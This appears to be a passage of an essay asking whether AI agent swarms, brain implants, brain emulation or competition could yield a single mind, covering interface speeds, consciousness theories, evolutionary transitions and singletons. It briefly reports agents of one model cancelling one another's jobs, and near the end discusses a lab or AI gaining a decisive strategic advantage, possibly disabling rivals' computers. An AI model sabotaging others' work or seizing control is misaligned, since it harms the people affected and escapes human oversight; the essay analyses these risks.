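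In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that AI able to do everything people routinely do may first appear as a patchwork of narrower agents that pass work to one another. For a financial report, one agent could search for news and company filings, another could extract the figures, a third could analyse them, and a fourth could assign the work and combine the results. Using specialists would often cost less than using one general model. The patchwork could also include human experts, hired by agents for narrow tasks. In *From AGI to ASI*, Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026) list large collectives of agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new methods and recursive improvement.

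Kim's results support the patchwork idea for work that can be split into separate parts, and teams gained most on financial analysis. Neither these results nor the studies of voting and debate support the hope that many copies of one model will be much cleverer than one copy. The most promising collectives have members with different information, tools or training.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that using many agents mostly makes work faster, while their ability to solve harder problems grows logarithmically with their number or more slowly. On a logarithmic curve, going from 1,000 agents to 10,000 adds only as much ability as going from 100 to 1,000. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Naam also notes that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before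 but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments.

Naam's comparison is imperfect because most team experiments give all the agents one question and measure accuracy, while a laboratory has thousands of questions, and ten agents can work on ten of them at once. The growth law for AI software depends on the speed of research, and Naam agrees that swarms increase it. His evidence is strongest against the claim that a swarm could make conceptual breakthroughs that no single agent can, which he thinks self-sustaining improvement would require.

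Mathematics is the best case for swarms, because a correct proof is much easier to recognise than to find. If somebody can check the answers, only one agent has to succeed. When N independent agents each have a chance p of finding an idea, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With 10,000 agents and a 1 in 10,000 chance each, that is about 63 percent. In 2026 OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours, about a century of work for one agent, to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. But if a shared blind spot makes p zero, adding more copies won't help.

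Tomašev and colleagues would call a group a patchwork intelligence if it routinely solved problems, across many fields, that none of its members could solve alone. The size of the Navier–Stokes swarm doesn't show whether it met this standard, even in mathematics. OpenAI could find out by giving a single agent, or a much smaller swarm, the same total computing time on problems of similar difficulty.

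## Whether linked brains and machines could become one mind

A swarm of agents can solve a problem together without becoming one mind. A merged mind would need closer links, and the two main proposals are to wire brains to machines and to one another, or to copy brains into computers and join the copies. Vance reports in *The Merge* that people in Silicon Valley call the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one "the Merge". Vance's subject is Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down and in January 2024 became the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. Arbaugh uses it to move a cursor, which is far short of merging with a machine.

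### How fast an implant can read a brain

A brain-computer interface records the activity of neurons and translates it into commands for a machine. The best speech interfaces record from the area that controls the mouth and throat, so the user has to try to speak, even if no sound comes out. Software converts the signals into likely speech sounds, and a language model converts the sounds into words.

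*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech and cursor control* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) provides the longest record of everyday use. The participant is a man with 256 electrodes in his brain and ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. Over nearly two years at home, he produced almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute, and he rated 92 percent of his sentences at least mostly correct, including those he had fixed himself. In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, more than 99 percent of the words were correct at about 31 words a minute when he tried to voice them, and 96.5 percent were correct at 50 words a minute when he mouthed them silently.

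The fastest speech implant in *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a review of the field, reached a median of 78 words a minute in 2023, with a quarter of the words wrong. People converse at about 160 words a minute and type on a phone at 36, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports typing by implant at 22 words a minute, with 1.6 percent of words wrong. Neuralink's users have reached 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, which relies on the company's own posts. In November a Shanghai team said that a woman with ALS could produce 80 to 110 Chinese characters a minute. The team has only this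 one patient and has not published a paper, according to Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026).

Very few people have such devices. Peel, Bott and Cookson put the world total at under 200 in September 2026 in *تدفق الاستثمارات على شريحة «قراءة الأفكار»*. About 120 patients in China had lived with implants for more than a month by late 2026, according to Global Times' *China to build national BCI data center to speed up innovation*. Neuralink counted 21 in January.

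Neuralink said that in 2026 it would go from 1,000 electrodes to 3,000 and aim for 140 words a minute in its speech trial. In late October Musk predicted that its implant would outpace the fastest human speech and typing within a few years. In March, China's regulator became the first in the world to approve an implant for sale, a device that helps people with spinal injuries move a hand. Chip's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) describes a participant in the speech trial who can give orders to Grok, an AI agent, through the implant. Neuralink has published no figures for the speed or accuracy of this feature, and only one person has tried it. The American company Synchron stopped enrolling patients for its second-generation device. According to *Имплант для управления компьютером силой мысли не прошёл первые испытания* (2026),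 the fault lay in a cable between the implant and the electronics elsewhere in the body. Faster AI research would not obviously help much with hardware faults like this one.

All these devices carry information out of the brain. A 2026 review, *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, points out that speech implants send nothing back in.

### From one brain to another

In *BrainNet*, Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2018) linked the brains of three people so that they could play a simple version of Tetris. Two "senders" could see the whole screen and knew whether the falling block had to turn to fill the gap. The "receiver" could not see the gap and decided whether to turn the block using information sent into their brain.

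Each sender looked at a light flashing 17 times a second to rotate the block, or at one flashing 15 times a second to leave it as it was. Electrodes on the scalp picked up the matching rhythm in the brain. A computer sent the answer over the Internet to a magnetic coil at the back of the receiver's head, and a pulse from the coil made the receiver see a flash of light for "yes" and nothing for "no". The receiver then chose whether to rotate the block, also by looking at flashing lights. The senders saw the choice and could send a correction.

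Five groups of three played 16 rounds each and answered 81 percent correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The software made one sender in each group give the wrong answer in ten of the 16 rounds, and receivers learned to follow the other sender. Each message held at most one bit, the information in a single yes or no. The reliable senders' answers shared only 0.34 bits with the receivers' decisions, and the unreliable senders' answers shared 0.05. Saying "rotate" aloud would have worked better.

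Jiang and colleagues suggest that a server on the Internet could someday connect brains worldwide in this way, and engineers still cite the idea. *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026) presents an "Internet of Brains" as something that faster mobile networks could make practical. But an old telephone line could carry everything the three players sent, so network speed is not the obstacle.

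### What the rates imply for a merger

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed many kinds of human behaviour in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* and found that people think and act at about 10 bits a second. For example, a fast typist at 120 words a minute presses about ten keys a second, and each letter carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. The count leaves out details that don't affect the text, such as how hard the finger lands. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites higher estimates for speech, 39 bits a second at the level of sounds and about 13 at the level of words.

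The connection between the two halves of the brain has a much higher capacity. Francisco Aboitiz and colleagues estimated in 1992 that the corpus callosum, the bundle joining the halves, has about 200 million fibres. Nobody knows how much information each fibre carries, but even at one bit a second, the total would be 200 million bits a second.

| Link | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| BrainNet | At most 1 per message |
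| Cursor control, Neuralink's fastest reported user | Just over 10 |
| Speech implant at 56 words a minute | 5 to 14 |
| Ordinary speech | 13 to 39 |
| Human thought and action, by Zheng and Meister's estimate | About 10 |
| One eye to the brain | About 10 million |
| One half of the brain to the other, at 1 bit per fibre | About 200 million |

The row for the speech implant scales ordinary speech down from 160 words a minute to 56.

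If Zheng and Meister are right, improving brain implants would soon stop making communication faster. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) repeats their half-joking prediction that typing through a Neuralink with a huge number of channels would be about as fast as a phone call. Paradromics, a rival company, reports more than 200 bits a second on its *Clinical Study* page, but it measured this in sheep, by playing tones and using the implant's signals to identify which ones they had heard. That is a fair measure of the device, but not of how quickly a person can decide what to say.

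*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an objection from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who think the ten-bit limit applies to deliberate thought, while the unconscious control of movement carries much more. This matters for a merger because the two halves of a brain exchange half-processed signals that people aren't aware of, rather than finished sentences. Two people joined at that level might get round the limit, but the link would need a huge number of channels and would have to write signals to the brain as well as read them.

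The number of channels a merger would need is uncertain. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Tyler Santander and colleagues (2025) studied patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum. One patient kept about a centimetre of it, and the two halves of that brain still worked together almost normally. If a tenth of the fibres is enough, a similar merger needs about 20 million channels, which is nearly 13 doublings from 3,000. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years. At that pace, 13 doublings take about 90 years, and the merger Kurzweil predicts for 2045 would have only some 20,000 channels. If the number doubled every two years, the pace of computer chips, 13 doublings would take about 25 years. Each new generation also needs surgery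 and trials in people, so I would treat 25 years as close to the minimum for this route, unless someone finds a way to reach neurons without threading wires to them.

### Copying a brain into a computer

Whole brain emulation would avoid the wires. Engineers would map a brain in enough detail to run a working copy as software.

John White and colleagues published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, but nobody has yet produced a simulation that does everything the worm does, including learning. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned that map into a simple simulation. When they switched on the neurons that taste sugar, the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts also became active. About nine in ten of the predictions they could check against real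 flies were correct. This is impressive for a model that treats every neuron as nearly the same simple unit, though it covers only feeding and grooming.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as an adult fruit fly's. In 2024, Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues reported mapping about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, which took 1.4 petabytes of images. A whole brain is about 1.2 million times larger and would need around 1.7 million petabytes at the same resolution. The method also requires dead tissue cut into extremely thin slices.

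Computing power is less of an obstacle. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) that simulating a human brain with simple neurons would take about 10^18 operations a second, which the largest supercomputers now reach. Simulating the detailed electrical behaviour of each cell would take about 10^22. In 2024 a team at Fudan University reported running a network of 86 billion simple neurons on 14,012 graphics chips. The team estimated the network's connections from brain scans of a living person, which are far too coarse to show individual synapses (the junctions between neurons), so the network is not a copy of anyone's brain. Even a perfect wiring diagram would leave out how strong each connection is and how it changes with experience. A copy made without that information would probably have no memories.

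AI could speed up the tracing of neurons in images, which used to take people years, but it cannot supply measurements that nobody has taken. Emulating a human brain therefore looks further away than AI that matches people at research, and if it comes early, that will probably be because such AI helped.

### Why copies would merge more easily

Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, describe two ways minds might join. The first starts with an exocortex, an artificial extension that a brain learns to use as part of itself. They argue this could work because the whole cortex seems to process information similarly, and its areas already learn to communicate with one another. Connecting two people's exocortices would be like a split-brain operation in reverse. As a person's biological brain aged, more and more of the person might come to exist in the exocortex.

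The second way is open to minds that are already software. Connecting them requires no surgery, and a copy can pass on memories directly. Suppose that a human mind has 100 trillion connections and that each takes one byte to describe. A network link of 100 gigabits a second would transfer all of that data in a little over two hours, compared with two and a half million years at ten bits a second.

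Merging knowledge takes more than moving data. Two strangers who both know what a dog is store that knowledge in different neurons, so one person's connection strengths would be meaningless in the other's brain. Copies of a single mind start with the same wiring and code, so they need to reconcile only what has changed since they diverged.

Artificial neural networks are easier to merge when they share a starting point. In *Model soups*, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues (2022) averaged the weights of several models that had been trained further from the same starting point. On image recognition, the averaged model often did better than the best of the originals. Averaging two networks that were trained separately usually produces one that performs badly, even if both are excellent. Suppose the first unit detects edges and the second detects colours in one network, and the reverse is true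 in the other. Each unit in the averaged network would then be half edge detector and half colour detector. Researchers can sometimes fix this by working out which units correspond before averaging.

Laboratories use the same method to train AI models. Thousands of chips hold copies of one model, each copy learns from different data, and the copies pool their changes many times an hour. In this narrow sense, machine minds already merge by copying. The pooling works because the copies never drift far apart. Merging a person with a copy that had lived separately for ten years would be harder, and merging two different people harder still. Averaging might also blur whatever only one of them had learned.

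### What would make it one agent

Suppose that the link works. The result might be one agent, one subject of experience, both, or neither.

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit count a group as an agent if it forms its own beliefs and goals, acts on them, and keeps them reasonably consistent. They show that this takes more than adding up votes. Suppose three linked people have agreed to repair a dam if, and only if, it is weak and they can afford the repair.

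| | The dam is weak | They can afford it | Repair the dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's opinions are consistent, but the majority's are not. List and Pettit proved that no method can guarantee consistent results if it decides each question only by the members' opinions on that question and treats all members and all questions alike. To act sensibly, the group has to settle some questions by its own earlier commitments, and it may then hold a view that most of its members reject. Ana, Ben and Cara, for example, would repair the dam as a group although two of them are against it.

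Courts and companies routinely form a common view and act on it, using nothing faster than speech and paper. A group can therefore be one agent without wired brains, and bandwidth sets no minimum time for becoming one. The group does need a procedure that its members accept and that covers the important decisions. Humanity as a whole has no such procedure. The world's Internet users solve problems together but have no common view on which they act, so by this test the global brain is not yet an agent, though several companies within it are.

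### What would make it one consciousness

In *What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?* (2018), List argues that a group such as a company can have beliefs and aims without having any experience, because its members are too loosely connected. How much connection a group would need to be conscious depends on which theory of consciousness is right.

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, starts from the fact that most of the brain's work is unconscious. Specialised systems, such as those for vision, memory and movement, run in parallel, and their results compete for a small shared workspace. The winning results are broadcast to all the systems at once, and according to the theory, being conscious of something consists of this broadcast.

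Two people in conversation have separate workspaces, since each can hear a remark and ignore it. To share one, a sight that won the competition in one brain would have to reach memory, speech and planning in both, and thoughts in either brain would have to compete for the same place. An experimenter could test for this with two targets flashed within about half a second of each other. A person shown both often misses the second because they are still taking in the first. If two linked brains shared a workspace, showing the first target to one person should often make the other miss the second.

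According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, a whole and its parts can never both be conscious. Tononi measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ (phi), which is roughly how much the whole system's power to affect itself exceeds that of its parts when the system is divided at its weakest point. Under the theory's exclusion rule, when candidates for consciousness overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious.

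Christof Koch, who defends integrated information theory, has imagined joining two brains one fibre at a time. Suppose each brain has a Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information, of 100 (the numbers are invented). As fibres are added, the Φ of the pair might rise from 5 to 50 to 99, and there would still be two people, each perhaps a little affected by the other. On this view, when it reaches 101, both streams of experience suddenly stop and a single new one begins, even if the connection took decades to build. Neither person's outward behaviour need change much at that moment.

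Φ depends on a machine's physical wiring, not its program, and Tononi and Koch hold that ordinary digital computers have almost no Φ. On this view, emulated people running on such computers would not be conscious, and merging them would not create a conscious mind. Under global workspace theory, running the right program would be enough for consciousness.

Neither theory is well enough supported to decide the question. In 2025 the Cogitate collaboration published the results of an experiment with 256 participants that supporters of both theories had helped design. Some predictions of each theory failed. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers had signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. That was too harsh for a theory that can fail a test, but the theory's exclusion rule is an assumption, much like an axiom, that no experiment has confirmed.

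### Schwitzgebel's argument about the United States

Perhaps a group can have a mind without any new links between its members. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2015) argued in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* that materialists, who think consciousness depends on how matter is organised, should take seriously the possibility that some groups already have experiences.

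Materialists usually grant that a rabbit is conscious, so on their view consciousness doesn't require very sophisticated organisation. They would also grant that a suitably clever alien is conscious, whatever its body. Schwitzgebel imagines intelligent creatures whose thinking parts can detach and communicate by light, and others whose heads contain ant colonies instead of neurons. If these creatures behave as intelligently as we do, it seems prejudiced to deny that they are conscious because their parts are separated or are themselves animals. By the same reasoning, the United States might be conscious. Its parts are people, who exchange vast amounts of information. It also watches its surroundings, defends its borders, takes in resources, reports on its own condition and responds to threats, so Schwitzgebel asks what a rabbit has that the country lacks.

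Limited reach may better explain why a country is not already one mind than a lack of information does. A neuron affects thousands of others within a fraction of a second, while most of what a person says reaches a handful of people, who then think it over. The gap in the quantity of information is fairly modest. At ten bits a second each, some 340 million Americans put out about 3.4 billion bits a second, and one brain's 86 billion neurons, at a crude one bit a second each, put out about 25 times as much.

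One reply is that nothing with conscious parts is itself conscious. Tononi's exclusion rule is the best-known version of this rule against nesting. Schwitzgebel answers with an example from the philosopher Ned Block. Suppose you moved to a region of space where matter consists of tiny conscious creatures that behave exactly like our particles. As you ate and breathed, they would gradually replace the matter in your brain. You would notice nothing and go on talking about your experiences, and it is hard to believe that you would have stopped being conscious because your neurons were now made of conscious creatures.

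François Kammerer (2015) defends a narrower rule. Roughly, a group is not conscious if it is organised as it is only because its members understand the group and act on that understanding. This handles both cases, since Americans know about America but Block's creatures know nothing about you. However, it is not obvious why what a system's parts think about should affect whether the system has experiences. A third reply is that consciousness needs a particular architecture, such as a workspace, which rabbits have and countries don't. I find this the most promising because it explains why rabbits and countries would differ. But Schwitzgebel can point to national news as a kind of broadcast, and the reply's defenders then have to say how fast and how complete a broadcast must be.

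Schwitzgebel concludes that any worked-out theory of consciousness will have some bizarre consequence, and he does not urge readers to believe that the United States is conscious. If his argument about the country succeeds, a worldwide network could become conscious, or already be conscious, without brain implants, and none of its members would be able to tell.

### Brains cut in two and brains joined together

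Two kinds of real people come close to these thought experiments.

Surgeons have sometimes cut the corpus callosum to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. Afterwards, what a patient sees on the left goes only to the right half of the brain, which controls the left hand and usually cannot speak. In one test, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient's left hemisphere a chicken's claw and the right a snowy scene, and asked him to pick matching pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left a shovel. When they asked why, he said you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The snowy scene had not reached the speaking half of his brain, and he made up a reason without hesitation.

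Although that looks like two minds in one head, split-brain patients go about their lives as one person. *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (Pinto et al., 2017) found that two patients could report, by speech or with either hand, whether and where something had appeared anywhere in view, but could not compare an object on the left with one on the right. Gazzaniga and others replied that the halves of the brain may still share some information through deeper pathways, or give each other cues, as when one half notices where the eyes have turned. If cues explain the results, two subjects can pass for one by watching each other closely, so smooth joint action by a merged pair would not prove that they had a single mind.

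Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are the nearest thing to the opposite operation. They are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their thalami, which relay most sensory signals. Their family and film-makers have described one twin naming what is in front of the other's eyes. Tatiana, who doesn't like ketchup, once tried to scrape it off her own tongue while Krista was eating it. Each can move some of the other's limbs, and they say they can talk to each other silently.

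The evidence about the twins comes mostly from relatives, journalists and informal tests, and scientists have published very little controlled work on them. But nobody who meets them seems to doubt that they are two people with different tastes, moods and opinions. They appear to share some experiences without sharing a self. If so, minds merge by degrees and one kind of content at a time, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden switch from two minds to one. Tononi could reply that the same mouth causes a separate experience of the ketchup in each twin, and no behavioural test so far would settle whether that is right.

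The twins' brains also had twenty years, starting before birth, to learn each other's signals. Two adults linked by surgery might never learn to do this, or might need years of practice, which is another reason to expect wired mergers to be slow.

### Whether anyone would survive a merger

If two people became one, it is unclear whether they would gain a larger life or cease to exist. Derek Parfit discusses this question in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If A and B fuse into C, they cannot both be the same person as C, because A and B would then be the same person as each other, and they were two people. So at least one of them is not C, and there is no reason to favour either.

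Parfit thought this sounds worse than it is, because what matters in survival is psychological connection, not identity. Such connection consists of things such as memories, intentions, beliefs and traits that carry over from one time to another, and it can be stronger or weaker. In his account of fusion, compatible traits survive together and conflicting ones cancel or weaken, so whether to welcome fusion depends on the partner. Somebody who fused with a person of similar character might lose no more than people lose in an ordinary decade, while somebody who fused with an opposite might keep very little.

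Parfit also suggested a rough threshold. Someone is strongly connected from one day to the next if they keep at least half of the psychological links that hold over a day in nearly every actual life. A chain of strongly connected days makes a continuing person, in the sense that matters, however much that person changes along the way. If two people fuse overnight and each keeps 60 percent of their usual links, both meet the threshold. If ten people fuse overnight into a mind no bigger than one of theirs, each keeps about a tenth, and all ten fall short. If the same merger is spread over thirty years, no single day breaks the chain. On Parfit's view, then, whether people survive a merger could depend on its speed, although anyone who cares about ending up recognisably themselves may not be much comforted by a chain of small steps.

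A larger mind could also keep everyone's memories in full. But a person who used to make their own decisions would have a tenth of the say in a mind of ten people, and an eight-billionth in a mind that included everyone.

Philosophers who think that a person is a living human animal, as Eric Olson does, would judge linking brains differently from merging uploaded copies. Two people whose brains are wired together are still two animals, or at most a pair like the conjoined Hogan twins, so both survive whatever happens to their thoughts. On their view, copying someone into a computer and discarding the body kills that person, and any later merger of the copies happens to others. Parfit would worry less about copying. If a copy works separately for an hour and then merges back into the original with its memories intact, hardly anything is lost. If the merger fails and someone deletes the copy,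 that is about as bad, on his view, as forgetting an hour.

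## Whether competition would leave one mind or many

Competition can merge separate organisms without any of them choosing it. The cells of every animal descend from cells that lived and reproduced alone, and natural selection joined them because some groups left more descendants than solitary cells did. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described several such steps in their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. Genes joined into chromosomes, two kinds of microbe into the complex cell, cells into animals and plants, and insects into colonies. Some biologists now ask whether people and AI could be the next to merge. Competition could also lead to a single mind more directly, if one competitor got far enough ahead to control the rest.

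### How separate organisms become one

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) sets two conditions for a transition. Afterwards, the former individuals can reproduce only as parts of the larger unit. They also have so little conflict with one another that biologists can treat the whole as one organism with one purpose.

Within a species, the group forms first and becomes more tightly integrated later, largely through division of labour. Some bacteria need both sunlight and nitrogen, but photosynthesis releases oxygen, which quickly destroys the enzyme that captures nitrogen. So some cells photosynthesise while others capture nitrogen. Specialists can then lose abilities they no longer use. In the higher termites, queens cannot rear their young and workers cannot reproduce, so neither can go back to living alone.

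Cheating is the main obstacle. A member that takes the group's benefits but puts its effort into its own reproduction leaves more offspring than its neighbours, and cheating spreads. In transitions within a species, what usually prevents this is the way the group forms. An insect that helps its mother raise young passes on its own genes indirectly, because its siblings share many of them. If the mother mates with one male for life, the helper is as closely related to a sibling as to a child of its own. It therefore gains most from whatever produces the most young, which is also best for the colony. If she mates with many males, a sibling is worth only about half as much to the helper as a child. A helper that could raise 1.5 siblings at the cost of one child would then refuse, although the colony would gain. (The sums differ for ants and bees, whose males hatch from unfertilised eggs.)

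West and colleagues find that permanent many-celled bodies have evolved only where cells stay together after dividing, and permanent insect colonies only where offspring stayed to help a monogamous or asexual parent. Suppressing cheats seems to matter less. Honeybee workers destroy one another's eggs so efficiently that a worker gains little by laying any, but this is an exception. Complete suppression is hard to evolve because partial suppression often brings most of the benefit.

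Unrelated partners can merge too, as the ancestors of the complex cell did. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* uses the biologist David Queller's terms, "egalitarian" for mergers of unrelated partners and "fraternal" for mergers of relatives. Unrelated partners have the same interests if one lives in the other and passes only from host parents to their offspring, since it can then spread only by helping its host reproduce. Any union of people and AI would be closer to an egalitarian merger.

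### People and AI under the same conditions

West and colleagues say humans have not made a transition because they fail both conditions. The ecologist Yohay Carmel argues the opposite in *Human societal development*. Nejad Kourki (2025) reports in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* that Carmel counts six transitions, from early farming villages through city-states and empires to, tentatively, today's global network. Societies have grown, and their members have become more specialised and more dependent on one another. But no society has a caste that does all the breeding, so people's reproductive interests remain separate.

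Copies of one AI model seem more promising candidates for a single mind because they start out identical, like the cells of a body. But their instructions can still give them different aims. In the *Worse Together* experiments, agents running the same model but serving different people sometimes cancelled one another's jobs. People and AI already divide labour, but their dependence is mostly one-way. AI systems need people to build chips and supply electricity, while people can still live and have children without AI.

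*Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), by the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg, argues that growing dependence could nevertheless make humans and AI a single unit of selection. They imagine a worldwide AI that is "nonreplicating, yet unified in function" and probably modifies its own code in response to feedback. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists early signs of this, including AI's influence on people's choice of partner, careers and access to education, and their reliance on it for memory and decisions. Eventually AI might become the information centre while people supplied energy and reproduction, much as the nucleus and the mitochondria divide the work of a cell. Rainey and Hochberg admit that the comparison is imperfect, because the two microbes that formed the complex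 cell were independent lineages, whereas people made AI.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, acknowledges a larger difficulty. An AI that persists without leaving descendants can change how people evolve, but the combination of people and AI does not itself reproduce. Selection could act on the combination if AI systems formed lineages of their own and became tied to people, or if children inherited their parents' AI. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, had already described how algorithms might pass from parents' devices to their children's. Families whose devices helped them raise more children would then spread both their genes and their software. But this would happen over human generations, ten of which take about 250 years, while AI companies replace their models within months.

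Rainey also warns that the lineage that starts a transition need not end up in charge. The microbe that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus, and people could end up in a similar position. But a composite of people and machines would not necessarily be a single mind. An oak is an evolutionary individual, but few people think it has a mind. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) treats what would make the composite a cognitive individual as a separate question.

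### The objection that there is only one planet

Natural selection works on populations, and there is only one world society. Stewart (2019), in *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity*, raises this objection even though he believes evolution tends towards ever larger cooperative units. At earlier steps, groups that cooperated better beat other groups, but global organisations will never compete with one another on Earth. Stewart concludes that humanity will have to build a global organism on purpose. This answers the objection by giving up the claim that selection will produce one, so the forecast depends on what people choose.

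Heylighen avoids the objection by defining life as self-production. He points out that a childless aunt is still alive, and that world society might someday have offspring in the form of colonies on other planets. But the aunt's body works because she descends from a long line of ancestors that reproduced. World society has no such ancestors, so selection could not have removed designs that fail.

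Another reply is that selection acts on groups below the global level. The historian Peter Turchin argues that war between societies, fought with new weapons such as chariots and firearms, made them larger and more cooperative. Nejad Kourki answers that selection can favour whatever lasts longest, grows fastest or leaves the most offspring, and that these have different effects. A clone of aspen trees can take over a hillside just by spreading, but the philosopher Kim Sterelny notes that having more cells does not make a large tree fitter. Complex adaptations, such as an eye, need many offspring that vary, and societies mostly persist or grow instead of producing daughter societies.

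Firms are a better candidate. They vary and compete, but they do not ordinarily reproduce. Rainey suggests that AI could change this if a firm's routines, knowledge, training methods and decision rules were stored in a portable system. The firm could then copy the system into a new setting and recruit new people to produce a similar descendant. Market competition would favour the firms that copied themselves most reliably, and these would tend to hire and keep people who complied with the AI's routines. Franchise chains already use manuals to copy some of their routines. Schönfeldt, in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, also considers organisations of people and AI that copy themselves as a candidate.

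This is the strongest reply because software copies quickly and accurately, but it leads to many human-machine firms rather than one. If one firm absorbed all the others, it would have won by growing, and selection between firms would stop.

### A single power at the top

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, writes that the highest authority in a singleton would be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A world government or an AI could be a singleton, and so could a universal moral code whose followers favoured one another, if it were prescriptive enough to coordinate the whole world. A singleton can contain billions of people with conflicting aims, as a democracy does, so one highest authority does not imply one mind.

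Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He cites the long trend from bands of hunters to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. But empires have broken up, and the number of independent states has risen greatly since 1945.

He also says people might want a singleton because it could stop arms races. Heylighen and Campbell (1995), in *Selection of Organization at the Social Level*, illustrate such races with the example of trees in a forest. Each tree grows taller to avoid its neighbours' shade. All of them end up with about as much light as before, but they need more water and nutrients and fall more easily in a storm. A tree that stopped growing taller on its own would be left in the shade. Heylighen and Campbell nevertheless expected the path to integration at the world level to be "long and difficult".

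A technological breakthrough could quickly leave a single winner. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead large enough for its holder to take complete control of the world. The holder could then stop anyone else from catching up. If progress in AI speeds itself up, even a lead of a few months might be large enough.

### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose two laboratories have the same chips, follow the growth law for AI software and fully automate their research, but one starts three months after the other. The first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months. If the returns to research, r, are 2, each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the last, and the leader completes its tenth doubling after 14.9 months. By then the rival has had 11.9 months and completed about 4.3 doublings, so the leader's software is about fifty times better. If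 every doubling instead takes 4.5 months, the rival stays two-thirds of a doubling behind, and the leader's software is about 1.6 times better.

| r | Leader's advantage after its 1st doubling | After its 5th | After its 10th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 times | 4.4 times | 52 times |
| 1.2 | 1.6 times | 2.1 times | 3.5 times |
| 1 | 1.6 times | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.8 | 1.6 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |

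Published estimates of r cover this whole range, so nobody can say yet whether a three-month lead is trivial or enormous. The gap also shows up late. Halfway to the tenth doubling, a leader with r = 2 is only about four times ahead, so an observer might think the race is close.

However much better the leader's software becomes, the rival remains only three months behind. If the leader's progress stops after ten doublings, perhaps at a ceiling, the rival catches up three months later, so the leader's software is more than ten times better for just under three months in all. Whether the advantage is decisive depends on what the leader can do in that time. It cannot build many factories, but it might disable the rival's computers. Chan and colleagues give cyberspace as an example of an area where a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one.

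A leader must also be willing to use its advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use that monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. An AI system with its own goals might not show the same restraint.

### What keeps several minds in the race

Methods spread when staff change jobs, researchers publish or spies steal files. If copying cut the rival's delay from three months to two weeks, the leader's advantage at the tenth doubling with r = 2 would fall from about fiftyfold to about fourfold. Stealing the model itself would close the gap at once, at least for a while. Anthropic gave fear of this as one reason for cutting METR's report. Secrecy probably has to be very good to preserve a large gap, because even a few weeks' delay is long when progress is at its fastest.

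Rivals can also use threats. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive lead might push other states to take or threaten pre-emptive action. This could persuade the leading state to slow down or share its technology, but it could also start a war. Rivals' nuclear weapons make conquest harder, since the leading state would have to be nearly certain of disabling all of them. Progress in technologies that favour defence would also help the weaker side.

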